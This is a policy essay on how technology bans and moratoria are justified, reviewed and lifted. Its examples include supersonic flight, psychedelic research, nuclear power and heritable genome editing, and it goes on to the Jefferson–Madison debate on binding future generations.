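An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people below hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for six months to see whether residents would get used to them. According to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*, the share who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73% during the test, and the FAA received more than 5,000 claims for damage.

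Nine years later the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special authorization. Its concern was noise, but it limited speed instead because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was poor. NASA considers this assessment fair for its time, since nobody then knew how to fly that fast without disturbing people below.

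The FAA foresaw that this might change. It allowed test flights partly so that future aircraft could show that their booms would not reach the ground, as it recalls in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), its proposal to replace the ban. Boom Supersonic did this on 10 February 2025, flying its aircraft at a height and speed at which the atmosphere bends the shock wave away before it reaches the ground.

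The ban permitted such tests but gave companies little reason to pay for them. A manufacturer that built a quieter aircraft still could not have sold it for passenger flights over land. Much of the research therefore fell to NASA, which did not need to sell aircraft. The FAA proposed noise standards for supersonic aircraft in 1990, but they covered only take-off and landing, and it withdrew them in 1994, saying that it needed more research. Peter Coen, who works on NASA's quiet supersonic aircraft, said that many people today do not even know about the ban, as one would expect from Freitas-Groff's explanation.

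In June 2025, President Trump gave the FAA 180 days to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land in an executive order, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*. The FAA missed that deadline and published its proposal in summer 2026. Public comments closed on 17 August, and the ban was still in force on 25 August, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The FAA aims to finish this rule and a second one on noise by mid-2027, according to its web page *Supersonic Flight*. Congress is also considering a bill on the subject, according to *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

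Under the proposal, an aircraft could fly at any speed as long as its boom raised the air pressure at the surface by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 18 times as strong, by Popular Science's figures. The magazine objects that the FAA wants to lift the ban before anyone has tested how communities respond to the new technology. NASA plans to fly its experimental X-59, which should produce a soft thump instead of a boom, over several communities and survey the residents. But the objection is weaker against this rule than it might seem, because the same pressure limit would apply to thumps. The lack of tests will matter more if the second rule allows louder flights.

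The FAA accepts that the concerns behind the ban "remain true today". People still dislike sonic booms, so the original reason still holds, but the use of speed as a substitute for noise is outdated.

### A ban that hid the evidence

The 1971 United Nations convention on psychotropic drugs put LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, in Schedule I, its strictest class. Governments later added MDMA (ecstasy). Nutt, King and Nichols (2013) write in *Effects of Schedule I drug laws on neuroscience research and treatment innovation* that these decisions did not consider the drugs' physical harms and rested on an assumption that they had no medical benefits. The controls then made it difficult, and often almost impossible, for researchers to test that assumption.

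Scientific American's *End the Ban on Psychoactive Drug Research* describes the same problem with cannabis. Doctors in many American states could recommend the drug, but because research was restricted, it remained unclear whether cannabis helped with nausea, multiple sclerosis and many other conditions.

Nutt and colleagues add that there was no process for reviewing the classifications, nationally or at the United Nations. This is slightly too strong, because the 1971 convention lets a government or the World Health Organization propose moving a drug to a different schedule. But nobody has to make such a proposal, and a good one would need the medical evidence that the controls make hard to collect.

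According to Imperial College London's *Drug laws censor science researchers*, the three scientists asked governments to exempt research from the strictest restrictions, and two British scientific associations supported them. The scientists could make this case without proving that the drugs worked. In *Illegal Drugs Laws* (2015), Nutt called for changes to the conventions and suggested that Britain meanwhile move cannabis to a less restrictive schedule. Britain did so for cannabis-based medicines in 2018, after the press reported on two boys with severe epilepsy whose families could not legally obtain treatment. Because of the publicity, ministers could now expect blame for keeping the restriction as well as for relaxing it.

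Nutt is a long-standing critic of drug laws. The controls did not stop all research, but trials of psychedelics were slow and expensive, and their results have not been entirely favourable. In August 2024 the American drug regulator declined to approve MDMA as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder and asked for another trial. One difficulty was that most participants could tell whether they had taken the drug, which may have influenced how they said they felt. This is a reason to doubt some of the claims for psychedelics, but also a reason to make better trials easier to run.

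### Nuclear power in Belgium and Denmark

In 2003 Belgium passed a law that banned new nuclear power stations and required each existing reactor to close after 40 years. As closures approached, parliament amended the law three times to let five of the seven reactors run longer. In May 2025 it repealed the phase-out by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions.

Denmark's parliament decided in 1985 that the country should plan its energy supply without nuclear power. The decision attracted much less attention than the Belgian law, because Denmark had no nuclear power stations to close. Forty years later, also in May 2025, the government reopened the question by announcing that it would study small modular reactors, but it did not lift the ban.

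Nuclear accidents were still possible and radioactive waste was still harmful. The main change was that both governments found it harder to do without nuclear power. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made imported gas expensive and unreliable, and governments had promised to cut emissions. Germany moved in the opposite direction after its 2011 moratorium, also without much new evidence about the safety of its own reactors. A ban can therefore become bad policy even if the original reason for it still holds, because the benefits it prevents have grown.

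The longer a ban lasts, the less a government gets back immediately by lifting it. After Belgium repealed its law, the reactors Tihange 1 and Doel 2 still closed that September and November, because operators plan closures and order fuel years in advance. Denmark would have more to build, since it shut down its research reactors around the turn of the century and has never licensed a commercial one.

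### In defence of old bans

A danger may look small because a ban has prevented it. Few Americans now remember what regular sonic booms were like, so asking them in a survey whether they would mind the booms would reveal little. The residents of Oklahoma City were better able to judge, and even they became less tolerant only after months of booms. Someone who wants to repeal a ban because nothing has gone wrong should first look at places or periods without one.

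Even those records can mislead when the harm is rare. Suppose an activity causes a disaster once every 200 years on average in each country that allows it. A country that allows it for 50 years has about a 78% chance of seeing no disaster, so a neighbour's good record is weak evidence of safety. Clean records from 20 countries over the same period would be much stronger evidence, because the chance that none of them has a disaster is below 1% if their risks are independent. A worldwide ban prevents this kind of comparison, which makes it harder to show whether the ban is needed.

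Critics of a prohibition may also stand to gain from its repeal. Before it drafted its proposal, the FAA held eight listening sessions with manufacturers and trade associations, which wanted to replace the speed limit. Residents could comment only once there was a proposal, and the people who would live under the new flight paths could not yet know that they would be affected. The manufacturers may be right about the technology, but an industry's support for repeal is not independent evidence that a danger has passed.

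### Four questions for a reviewer

A reviewer could first ask what the original reason for a ban was and whether it still holds, then whether evidence against that reason could have surfaced while the ban was in force, and whether legislators would adopt the ban today. The answers for three of the bans might look like this.

| Question | US ban on supersonic flight | Schedule I controls on psychedelics | Belgian nuclear phase-out |
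|---|---|---|---|
| What was the original reason? | Sonic booms, with no known acceptable level | Misuse, and an assumed lack of medical benefit | Accidents and radioactive waste |
| Does it still hold? | Yes for booms, no for flights whose booms never reach the ground | Uncertain | Largely, but the ban has become more costly |
| Could evidence against it have surfaced? | Yes, through authorized test flights | Only slowly and at great expense | Yes, from reactors in Belgium and abroad |
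| Would legislators adopt it today? | Probably a noise limit instead | Perhaps for general use, but with easier access for research | No; parliament repealed it in 2025 |

The reviewer should look for the original reason for a ban in documents from when it was adopted, because supporters often replace a weak reason with a better one later. If there were several reasons, each needs its own answer.

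A lack of evidence that a banned technology is safe means little if the ban blocked the research that could have produced it. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is an even chance that a technology is safe. If it is safe, decades of open research would have had an 80% chance of proving it, while research under a strict ban would have had only a 5% chance. If no proof has appeared after open research, the reviewer should put the chance that the technology is safe at about 17%. If none has appeared under the strict ban, the chance should still be about 49%, and the sensible response is to permit contained research before deciding whether to repeal the ban.

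A ban stays in force if legislators do nothing, and a reviewer can remove that advantage by asking whether they would adopt it today. Because their experience comes from living with the ban, legislators need to consider what would happen without it. If they would choose a narrower rule, as with supersonic flight, the reviewer can recommend replacing the ban once that rule is ready. If supporters now rely on a new reason, such as the belief that killing whales is wrong, the reviewer should ask them to defend the ban as they would a new proposal.

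## How can the conditions for lifting a restraint be written so that they work?

When a ban doesn't say what would justify lifting it, later reviewers have to work out from old documents what would have satisfied the people who passed it. Legislators can avoid this by writing lifting criteria into the restraint. But some criteria are impossible to meet, and developers can meet others without making the technology safer. Drafters may also forget to say who decides whether the criteria have been met, or governments may change the criteria after someone has met them.

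### Proof that would take a catastrophe

Suppose a government will allow a technology once tests show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. That chance drops below 5% at 2,995 trials, so developers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total.

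A valve company can run 3,000 trials, but if every failure is a catastrophe, the trials themselves are a serious danger. Even a technology that fails only once in 10,000 uses, ten times better than the government requires, has about a 26% chance of causing at least one catastrophe during the trials. The condition would also keep out many technologies that meet the government's requirement. One that fails once in 2,000 uses has only a 22% chance of completing the trials without a failure.

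Testing safeguards separately can make such a condition achievable. Suppose a laboratory keeps a dangerous organism behind two barriers, both of which must fail for it to escape. If each barrier fails less than once in 32 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together less than once in 1,000. Researchers can test each barrier with a harmless organism, and if each goes through 117 trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that both meet the 1-in-32 limit. The failures may not be independent, however, since a fire or a careless employee might defeat both barriers at once.

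### California and the missing waste site

Politics can make some conditions impossible to meet. California has barred new nuclear power stations since 1976, when it amended the law that set up its energy commission (Independent Institute, *Ensuring Power Reliability in California*, 2026). The plants at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre were exempt. The statute (reproduced by Counsel Stack) allows new plants only after the commission finds that the federal government has approved a means of disposing of high-level nuclear waste and that the technology has been demonstrated. The state legislature can reject that finding.

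Under a companion section on reprocessing used fuel, in FindLaw's *California Code, Public Resources Code*, the commission must keep processing applications but may not grant a certificate until the requirements are met, so the ban continues if the commission makes no finding.

Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a permanent waste site in 1987, but the project met intense opposition. The federal government later abandoned it without an alternative, according to the Office of Representative Mike Levin's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station 2026 Report* (2026). Much of the recent federal effort has gone into interim storage, which would not meet a condition that requires disposal.

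A condition can go unmet for 50 years and still be well written. San Onofre still has more than 1,600 tons of used fuel about 100 feet from the Pacific, and opponents of new reactors can fairly say that the original problem remains. But the companies that want to build reactors cannot meet the condition themselves, because only the federal government can approve a disposal method. The drafters also set no date for reconsidering the ban if that approval never came.

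A condition about waste also doesn't allow for changes in the value of nuclear power. Penn (2026) reports in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* that California's lawmakers now worry much less about storing used fuel than about meeting their target of fully clean electricity by 2045. New Jersey had a similar condition for about 40 years, until Governor Mikie Sherrill signed a law in April 2026 that requires safe storage instead of permanent disposal. She called the old condition "an outdated standard that cannot be met", according to WHYY's *New Jersey lifts de-facto moratorium on new nuclear facilities*.

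### Passing the test without removing the danger

A 2026 California bill, as introduced, would have exempted "advanced nuclear reactors" from the state's moratorium and defined them partly by their reduced waste, according to the American Nuclear Society's *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium*. Companies could then have built these reactors even though the moratorium's waste condition remained in law and had not been met. This would be reasonable if the new designs produced so little waste that the old concern no longer applied, but WHYY mentions research suggesting that small modular reactors could produce more waste than conventional ones.

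Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026) reports that legislators cut the proposal down to a study days before a committee hearing. They passed it in that form in August. Opponents had also objected that the federal government was telling its nuclear regulator to promote the industry. If they are right, federal approval may become easier to obtain without the waste becoming any safer. California's law offers some protection because the state commission must find for itself that a disposal technology exists and works.

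Numerical criteria can also mislead. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so that descendants may inherit the change. In 2026 Kathy Niakan's team at Cambridge edited human embryos with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA, to study what a gene does, not to develop a treatment. *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* reports that 84.8% of 46 samples from 12 edited embryos had the intended edit, but only 37.0% had it in both copies of the gene throughout. If a developer had to show that a technique worked in "80% of samples" before using it for heritable editing, these results could pass or fail depending on what counted as working.

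Developers may also repeat a test until they pass it. If an unsafe technique has a 10% chance of passing by luck each time, a developer that runs the test seven times and reports only the best result has a 52% chance of reporting a pass. Drafters can prevent this by requiring developers to register every test in advance and by counting all the results.

### Two calls for a pause, and a ban

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The following March, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, led by the geneticist Eric Lander, called for a worldwide moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. As Time reported, they suggested a pause of about five years, after which a country that wanted to go ahead would share its plans, preferably two years in advance. It would also have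 to consult other countries, justify the proposed use through an open evaluation and show that its society broadly agreed. The group opposed an international ban, which they thought would be "too rigid", according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later*.

Critics objected to the proposal for different reasons. A commentary on Medical Xpress (2019) called the timeline arbitrary, because nobody could be certain that the technology would still be unfit for use in five years. Sarah Norcross of the Progress Educational Trust told BioNews that a moratorium would not have deterred He Jiankui, who had acted secretly and against a clear scientific consensus. Stop Designer Babies, a British campaign that wanted a permanent ban, saw the pause as a way to prepare the public to accept the technology.

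The five years would have ended in March 2024, but no legal restraint lapsed because the pause was voluntary. After that date, each country would have judged for itself whether it had met the conditions. Somebody would at least have had the authority to decide, but a government that hoped to attract fertility patients would have had an interest in finding that the conditions were met.

In May 2025 three organizations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable gene editing. Bruce Levine, a cancer gene therapy researcher, explained the length by saying that scientists lacked the tools to make such editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years". The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) also calls for stronger laws and restrictions on access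 to equipment, but does not specify who should decide what happens in 2035.

Europe already had a ban in Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty. The article allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. The convention provides for regular re-examination, and when the Council of Europe's bioethics committee re-examined Article 13 in the early 2020s, it decided that the conditions for amending it had not been met. The treaty does not set out those conditions, so supporters of an amendment cannot know in advance what would satisfy the committee. The ban applies only to countries that have ratified the convention, and some, including Britain, have not.

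### Conditions that change

In November 2025, the organizations behind that year's call added that heritable editing must remain off-limits until there were robust systems of governance, a compelling medical reason and proof of safety over several generations, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). They wanted safety data from several generations of primates first. Macaques start breeding at about four years old, so following three generations to adulthood would take roughly 14 years, longer than the moratorium itself. The organizations said ethical concerns would remain even then.

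Tim Hunt, who heads one of the three organizations, went further in August 2026. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argue against using the technology for "at least the next 10 years" and call for a moratorium until society reaches a consensus. The earliest end date had therefore moved from 2035 to 2036 in 15 months, and the time-limited moratorium had become partly conditional.

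Conditions can also become looser. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead with germline editing until the safety questions had been resolved and there was broad societal consensus. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* cites the German Ethics Council's observation that opinion then shifted subtly, from rejecting the technology while its risks were unknown to accepting it once they were known. Taken literally, both versions forbid the technology until its risks are known, but the second leads people to expect that it will eventually go ahead, and it no longer requires consensus.

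A government can change a condition in good faith. Older editing methods cut both strands of DNA and sometimes destroyed whole chromosomes. In *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, Hunt (2026) reports that base editing seems largely to avoid this, but it still makes some unintended edits and misses some cells. If a government in 2019 had made avoiding chromosome damage its only condition, it might now have to add another or approve an unsafe technique. Drafters can reduce this problem by including every danger they know about at the start. A government that later wants to add a condition should have to point to something the drafters could not have known.

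Voting rules affect how easily states can change a condition. The thirty states in the earlier example need 23 votes for any decision. If they still have to vote to end the restraint after the criteria have been met, any eight states can keep it in place and demand another condition. Opponents of whaling did much the same when they insisted on an inspection scheme once scientists had found a way to set catch limits. If the restraint instead ends automatically when a judge finds that the criteria have been met, adding a condition takes 23 votes.

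### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a technology has completed 300 trials without a failure. This shows with 95% confidence that it fails less often than about once in 100 uses, but not that it fails less often than once in 1,000. With this evidence, the restraint continues if developers must prove that the technology meets the stricter standard, but ends if opponents must prove that it does not.

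People who want a restraint usually place the burden of proof on those who want to use the technology, who often have more money for research and will benefit if it succeeds. In South Africa, the legal scholar Donrich Thaldar has argued for the opposite for heritable genome editing. He thinks the constitutional right to make one's own reproductive decisions should cover it, so the state would have to justify any restriction, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

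Supporters of a "precautionary pause" on deep-sea mining want it to last until there is proof that mining can avoid significant harm, or at least until regulations are finished. The members of the International Seabed Authority, the body responsible for the seabed in international waters, would probably decide whether those conditions had been met. But the United States is not a member, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered his government to speed up its own permits for mining there. A company may therefore be able to avoid the Authority's decision by applying for a US permit.

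The burden of proof is even heavier for mirror-image bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Immune systems might fail to recognize them. In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in the journal *Science* that nobody create such bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless "compelling evidence" emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The scientists also wanted research aimed at making the bacteria to stop. They did not set a numerical threshold for "compelling". A staged release would not help, because a single escape might be enough to cause the harm, so the evidence would have to come from work on separate molecules or on containment.

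| Draft | Who must prove the case | Who judges | By when | If the judge is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's nuclear law (1976) | Supporters of new reactors, using a federal approval | The state energy commission, subject to the legislature | No date | The ban continues |
| Lander and colleagues' call (2019) | A country that wants to allow editing | That country | After about five years, with two years' notice | The country should not proceed |
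| Three organizations' call (2025) | Supporters of editing | Nobody named | Ten years at first | Unclear |
| Oviedo Convention, Article 13 (1997) | Supporters of an amendment | The parties | Regular re-examination, but no deadline for a decision | The ban continues |
| "Precautionary pause" on seabed mining | Supporters of mining | Probably the Seabed Authority's members | No date | Disputed, because contractors claim a right to have their applications considered |
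| Recommendation on mirror-image bacteria (2024) | Anyone who wants to make them | Nobody named | No date | The recommendation stands, but only those who adopt it are bound |

None of the six has both a deadline for a decision and an independent judge. Leaving out one or both probably makes a draft easier to agree on, since people who disagree about how much evidence is enough can still sign it.

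### Can public consent be a condition?

Safety data cannot show whether people want a technology. Lander's group, the 2015 summit, and Smith and Hunt all made agreement within society a condition for allowing heritable genome editing. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) object in *Germline genome editing* that the phrase "broad societal consensus" wrongly suggests that all of society can take part, when poverty and other circumstances exclude much of the world.

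Consensus is also hard to measure. Hunt reports a 2026 survey in which most respondents in Britain, the Netherlands and Spain supported some use of genome editing in embryos. A supporter might call that consensus, while an opponent could point to the minority or to the wording of the question. Different measures can also conflict, as they did in New Zealand, where most people wanted to extend the moratorium on modified organisms but parliament voted to allow releases.

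Kaan and colleagues propose an "informed adaptive consensus" among scientists, clinicians and others directly involved, which would change as knowledge grew. Journals, funders and fertility clinics could enforce it by refusing to deal with people who ignored it. Such a group could respond to new findings faster than a legislature. But its members would often have a professional interest in the result, and Kaan and colleagues want scientists to speak up for the benefits of their work. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that start-ups are also pushing for edited pregnancies, so some of the people involved now have money at stake.

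A more workable condition would require a particular procedure, such as public hearings followed by a vote in parliament. Everyone would know whether the procedure had taken place, though it would not prove that society agreed. Consultation without such a procedure may never lead to a decision. South Africa's health research ethics council withdrew its guidance on heritable editing in 2025 after critics asked for wider consultation, and a national meeting in October 2026 ended without a decision on whether to allow it.

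### A clause for genome editing

British law already forbids starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo, and the ban has no end date. Parliament could make an exception for couples whose embryos would all inherit a serious disorder. Such couples are extremely rare, since most people at risk of passing on a disorder can use IVF and select an unaffected embryo. A clause for them might read as follows:

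1. Researchers shall measure the share of edited research embryos that contain an error, meaning at least one cell that lacks the intended edit or carries a harmful unintended one. Two laboratories with no stake in the technique shall examine every cell on the sixth day.
2. The results must show, with 95% confidence, that this share is below 1%. Researchers shall register every test in advance, and all results shall count.
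3. The fertility regulator, the HFEA, shall judge whether a technique meets the threshold.
4. The HFEA shall publish its finding within 12 months of receiving the results. If the technique passes, both Houses of Parliament shall vote within a further six months on whether to allow it.
5. The ban continues unless the HFEA finds that the technique passes and both Houses approve it. If the HFEA misses its deadline, the health secretary shall appoint another body to decide within six months.
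6. The HFEA may at first license no more than 20 pregnancies. All licences end if one of the children proves to have a harmful unintended edit, or if a clinic stops reporting on the children's health. New licences require a new finding and a new vote.

To meet the threshold, researchers would need 299 embryos without an error, or 473 if they found one. Niakan's team sampled only 12, but several laboratories might reach the threshold over some years. Her team's technique would probably fail, because it also changed a neighbouring letter of DNA in 10 of the 12 embryos. Such a change may be harmless in some genes, so the HFEA would have to define harm for each disorder before testing began.

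The clause relies on research embryos because, as Wits University describes, doctors cannot check every cell of an embryo without destroying it. They can test a few cells before transferring the embryo to the womb, but this cannot show that all the others have the right edit. The evidence therefore concerns how reliable the technique is in general. Reading a whole genome accurately from one cell is also hard. According to IOCB Prague, researchers at Columbia University have grown stem cells from edited embryos. These stem cells supply enough DNA for detailed checks and could help reveal unintended edits, but they descend from only part of the embryo and so cannot show whether the edit reached the rest.

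Even a perfect result on the sixth day would reveal little about a person's health at 40. The ethicist Laurie Zoloth told Hunt that nobody can run a trial of a pregnancy without producing a child. The HFEA can judge the laboratory evidence, but Parliament has to decide whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable. The clause therefore requires a vote in favour, whereas California's legislature needs to act only to reject the commission's finding. Parliament could refuse a technique that had passed every test, but it would have to do so openly instead of asking for one more study. Some opponents might not trust the HFEA to judge the evidence because it has already recommended a longer limit for embryo research. They could ask for a separate panel.

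The limit of 20 pregnancies reduces the harm from a mistake but provides little evidence of safety. If all 20 children were free of harmful edits, that would show with 95% confidence only that the error rate was below about 14%. If the true rate were 1%, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one child was affected and the ban returned. The ban would then prevent further pregnancies, but it could not remove the edit from children already born, who might pass it on.

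## May one generation bind later ones?

A person born with an edited gene may pass it on to descendants who had no say in the edit. A ban on editing also binds later people who had no say in it, but they can repeal it. This difference suggests that a generation unsure about a dangerous technology shows its successors more respect by banning it than by releasing it. The argument holds as long as later people can lift the ban in practice, which depends on the rules for repeal and on how living under the ban has affected them.

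### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, asked in a letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789 whether one generation has a right to bind another. He answered that it does not, because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use someone else's property and keep what it produces, without damaging it. Jefferson argued that a man's rights over his land end when he dies, so he cannot oblige the next occupant to pay his debts. A society has only the rights of its members added together, he reasoned, so a generation cannot oblige the next one to pay its debts either.

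To work out how long a generation lasts, Thomas Jefferson first imagined people who all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and so on. In a real society people are born and die all the time, so he set the limit at the point when most of the adults alive when a decision was made have died. From a French table of 23,994 deaths, he calculated that this took 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19. He wrote that enforcing a law for longer than that was "an act of force, and not of right".

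The 19-year figure depends on how long people live. If everyone died at 81, and adults' ages were evenly spread between 21 and 81, half of them would be dead after 30 years. Whatever the figure, the argument would give every technology ban an end date. With a 19-year limit, the British rule on embryo research would have expired in 2009, seven years before anyone could grow embryos long enough to come close to breaking it. The Antarctic mining ban would have expired in 2017.

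Jefferson expected the objection that later people could simply repeal a law they disliked. He replied that the power to repeal a law was not the same as an end date, because factions take over assemblies, bribes corrupt their members, and every proposal faces checks. Freitas-Groff's evidence that old policies survive mainly through inaction supports this argument.

By 1816 Jefferson was asking for less than he had in his earlier letter, which would have put a sunset clause in every law. He wrote to Samuel Kercheval that Virginia's constitution should provide for its own revision every 19 or 20 years, in effect a review clause, and that he was no advocate of "frequent and untried changes".

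### Madison's reply

Madison replied in February 1790 with *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, in which he considered constitutions, ordinary laws, and laws containing irrevocable promises, such as promises to repay public debts. He argued that a constitution that lapsed every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age and would encourage factions. It might also leave the country without a government if people failed to agree on a new constitution in time.

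Madison argued that if ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse with them unless legislators renewed the laws on time. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and shrewd people would profit at the expense of others. He also used Jefferson's point about repeal against him, since the obstacles that make it hard to repeal a bad law also make it hard to renew a good one.

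On debts, he argued that the living have a natural claim only to the unimproved earth, and that the improvements they inherit from earlier people come with some obligations. A debt incurred to repel an invasion, for example, may benefit people not yet born. In his view, the obligations that earlier generations leave to later ones must not exceed the benefits they pass on.

Finally, Madison thought that people tacitly consent to a law if they live under it without objecting. He argued that majority rule itself depends on this assumption. Nobody born into a society has expressly agreed to let the majority decide, so without tacit consent every law would need a new unanimous vote whenever someone came of age.

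His warning about a gap between laws applies especially to dangerous technologies. When the Swiss moratorium on modified crops lapsed for 11 weeks, parliament could backdate the renewal, but it could not have recalled an organism released in the meantime. Tacit consent is a weaker defence of a ban, because silence is little evidence of consent if people do not know that the law exists. Many Americans, for example, seem not to know about the ban on supersonic flight.

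Madison's comparison of burdens and benefits may justify a ban to some generations but not to others. Suppose a technology would bring immediate benefits but produce waste that starts to leak after a century. A ban would deprive the first three generations of those benefits and protect the fourth. The first three could fairly complain that they were giving up more than they gained. Jefferson provides the best answer to them, which is that people who have only a usufruct, a right to use property, may not ruin it for those who come next.

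### If later people can change their minds

Jefferson was writing about debts and laws, but his premise also counts against releasing something that nobody can take back. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* discusses his idea of usufruct as part of a doctrine of stewardship. A generation that releases a self-spreading organism binds all later ones without leaving them even the imperfect remedy of repeal.

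If one generation bans an organism instead of releasing it, the next can keep the ban or lift it. This is a reason to prefer the ban even if nobody knows which choice is right. The argument does not apply to a technology that people could withdraw without lasting damage.

It also assumes that later people can lift the ban if they want to. Entrenchment makes this less likely. In a simple model, let q be the chance that most people in the next generation will want the technology, and s the chance that they will manage to lift a ban if they do. If the present generation releases the technology, its successors get what they want with probability q. If it bans the technology, they get what they want with probability (1 − q) + qs. The ban is more likely to satisfy them if q is less than 1 / (2 − s).

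| Chance that a majority who want to lift the ban can do so | The ban is better if the chance that they will want the technology is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 100% | 100% |

A ban that nobody can ever lift has no advantage, and the people who impose it are only guessing what their successors will want. But the argument has some force even when repeal is difficult. If a majority has only a 50% chance of lifting the ban, the ban is still better unless there is at least a two-thirds chance that the majority will want the technology.

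The model covers only one later generation. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 10% chance of having a majority that wants to release the technology. If an ordinary majority can lift the ban, the chance that at least one of the ten will do so is about 65%, and every generation after that will have no choice. If a higher threshold cuts the chance to 2% per generation, the chance across all ten falls to about 18%. An entrenched ban therefore restricts the next generation partly for the sake of later ones, although the same threshold will restrict them too.

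A long ban may also change the people who have to judge it. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that trade, war and engineering reward people for understanding the world, so a society that stopped progressing might get worse at reasoning, including moral reasoning. Its example is Japan, whose isolation led to no great advance that the author knows of. This is thin evidence, and the worry applies more to a general halt in growth than to a ban on one technology. Freitas-Groff also found no sign that voters changed their minds because a policy had passed.

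Releasing a technology would also affect the people who later judge it. If a tenth of a country's population had edited genes, few people there could discuss gene editing without thinking of a friend or relative. Neither banning a technology nor releasing it leaves later people with a neutral point of view, but a ban that allows research at least lets them learn more before they decide.

People who live under a ban may lose benefits that no later repeal can restore. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether the living should be condemned to hold up a floor "for others some day to dance on". The asymmetry argument is vulnerable to this objection because it treats a society as one long-lived person. If a society permits a treatment after banning it for 50 years, the patients who died in the meantime never had the option of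 using it.

### Ulysses and his crew

People who defend entrenched laws often compare them to Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards it. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes the philosopher Spinoza's version of the comparison. Spinoza wrote that kings tell their judges to enforce the law even against the kings' own later commands. Ulysses' men obeyed his first order and ignored his later ones, and he thanked them afterwards.

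The political theorist Jon Elster calls this precommitment. He once thought of constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself, but he changed his mind. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000), he credits this change to the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster considers this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He points out that Ulysses not only had himself tied to the mast but also put wax in his rowers' ears.

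Governments sometimes try to bind themselves as Ulysses did, for example by banning a cheap refrigerant that they know they will later be tempted to allow again. But most people who vote to ban human cloning never wanted to clone anyone, so they are binding the few who do. As a ban gets older, it also binds more people who had no part in imposing it. In the society where everyone dies at 81, these people make up a sixth of adults after 10 years, half after 30 and all of them after 60.

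This suggests that a ban should become easier to repeal over time. For example, repeal might require a three-quarters majority for the first 20 years and a simple majority after that. But this would make an irreversible release easiest when few people remembered why their predecessors had feared it.

The political theorist Stephen Holmes offers a different defence of binding later generations, arguing in *Precommitment and the paradox of democracy* that inherited rules can increase people's power as well as limit it, because people need an agreed procedure before they can decide anything together. *Constitutional precommitment* (2009) judges such procedures by whether they leave people as partners in self-government or make some of them "a mere subject of the rule by others". Holmes's argument is convincing for a rule that sets out how later generations may lift a ban, but it gives much less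 support to a rule that prevents them from lifting it at all.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill take the idea of keeping choices open much further. As *What is existential security* explains, Ord wants humanity first to reach "a place of safety", where the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. A "long reflection" would follow, in which people would work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. Ord suggests that this might take centuries or more.

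MacAskill has suggested a long reflection of 10,000 years, and on another occasion perhaps a million, in interviews excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). His main reason is that even very thoughtful people make terrible moral mistakes. Aristotle defended slavery, and people today are probably wrong about something just as serious. If humanity could last for billions of years, MacAskill says, 10,000 years of thought would be like a few minutes spent choosing a career.

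The long reflection would be a conditional moratorium on irreversible choices. MacAskill hopes that people with different values would converge on a common goal, or at least agree on a compromise. He accepts that much more work is needed on how to organize the reflection, presumably including who would decide that people had reflected for long enough.

Stocker doubts that humanity could begin such a period without first making the choices it is supposed to postpone. Removing the danger of nuclear war might take a world government, for example, which could be very hard to undo. He also thinks that some group would eventually expect to gain by breaking the restraint, and that only authoritarian institutions could stop that group. The length of the period makes this a serious problem. For a restraint to have a 99% chance of lasting 10,000 years, the annual chance of someone breaking it could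 be no more than about one in a million. At one in 1,000, the restraint would more likely than not fail within 700 years.

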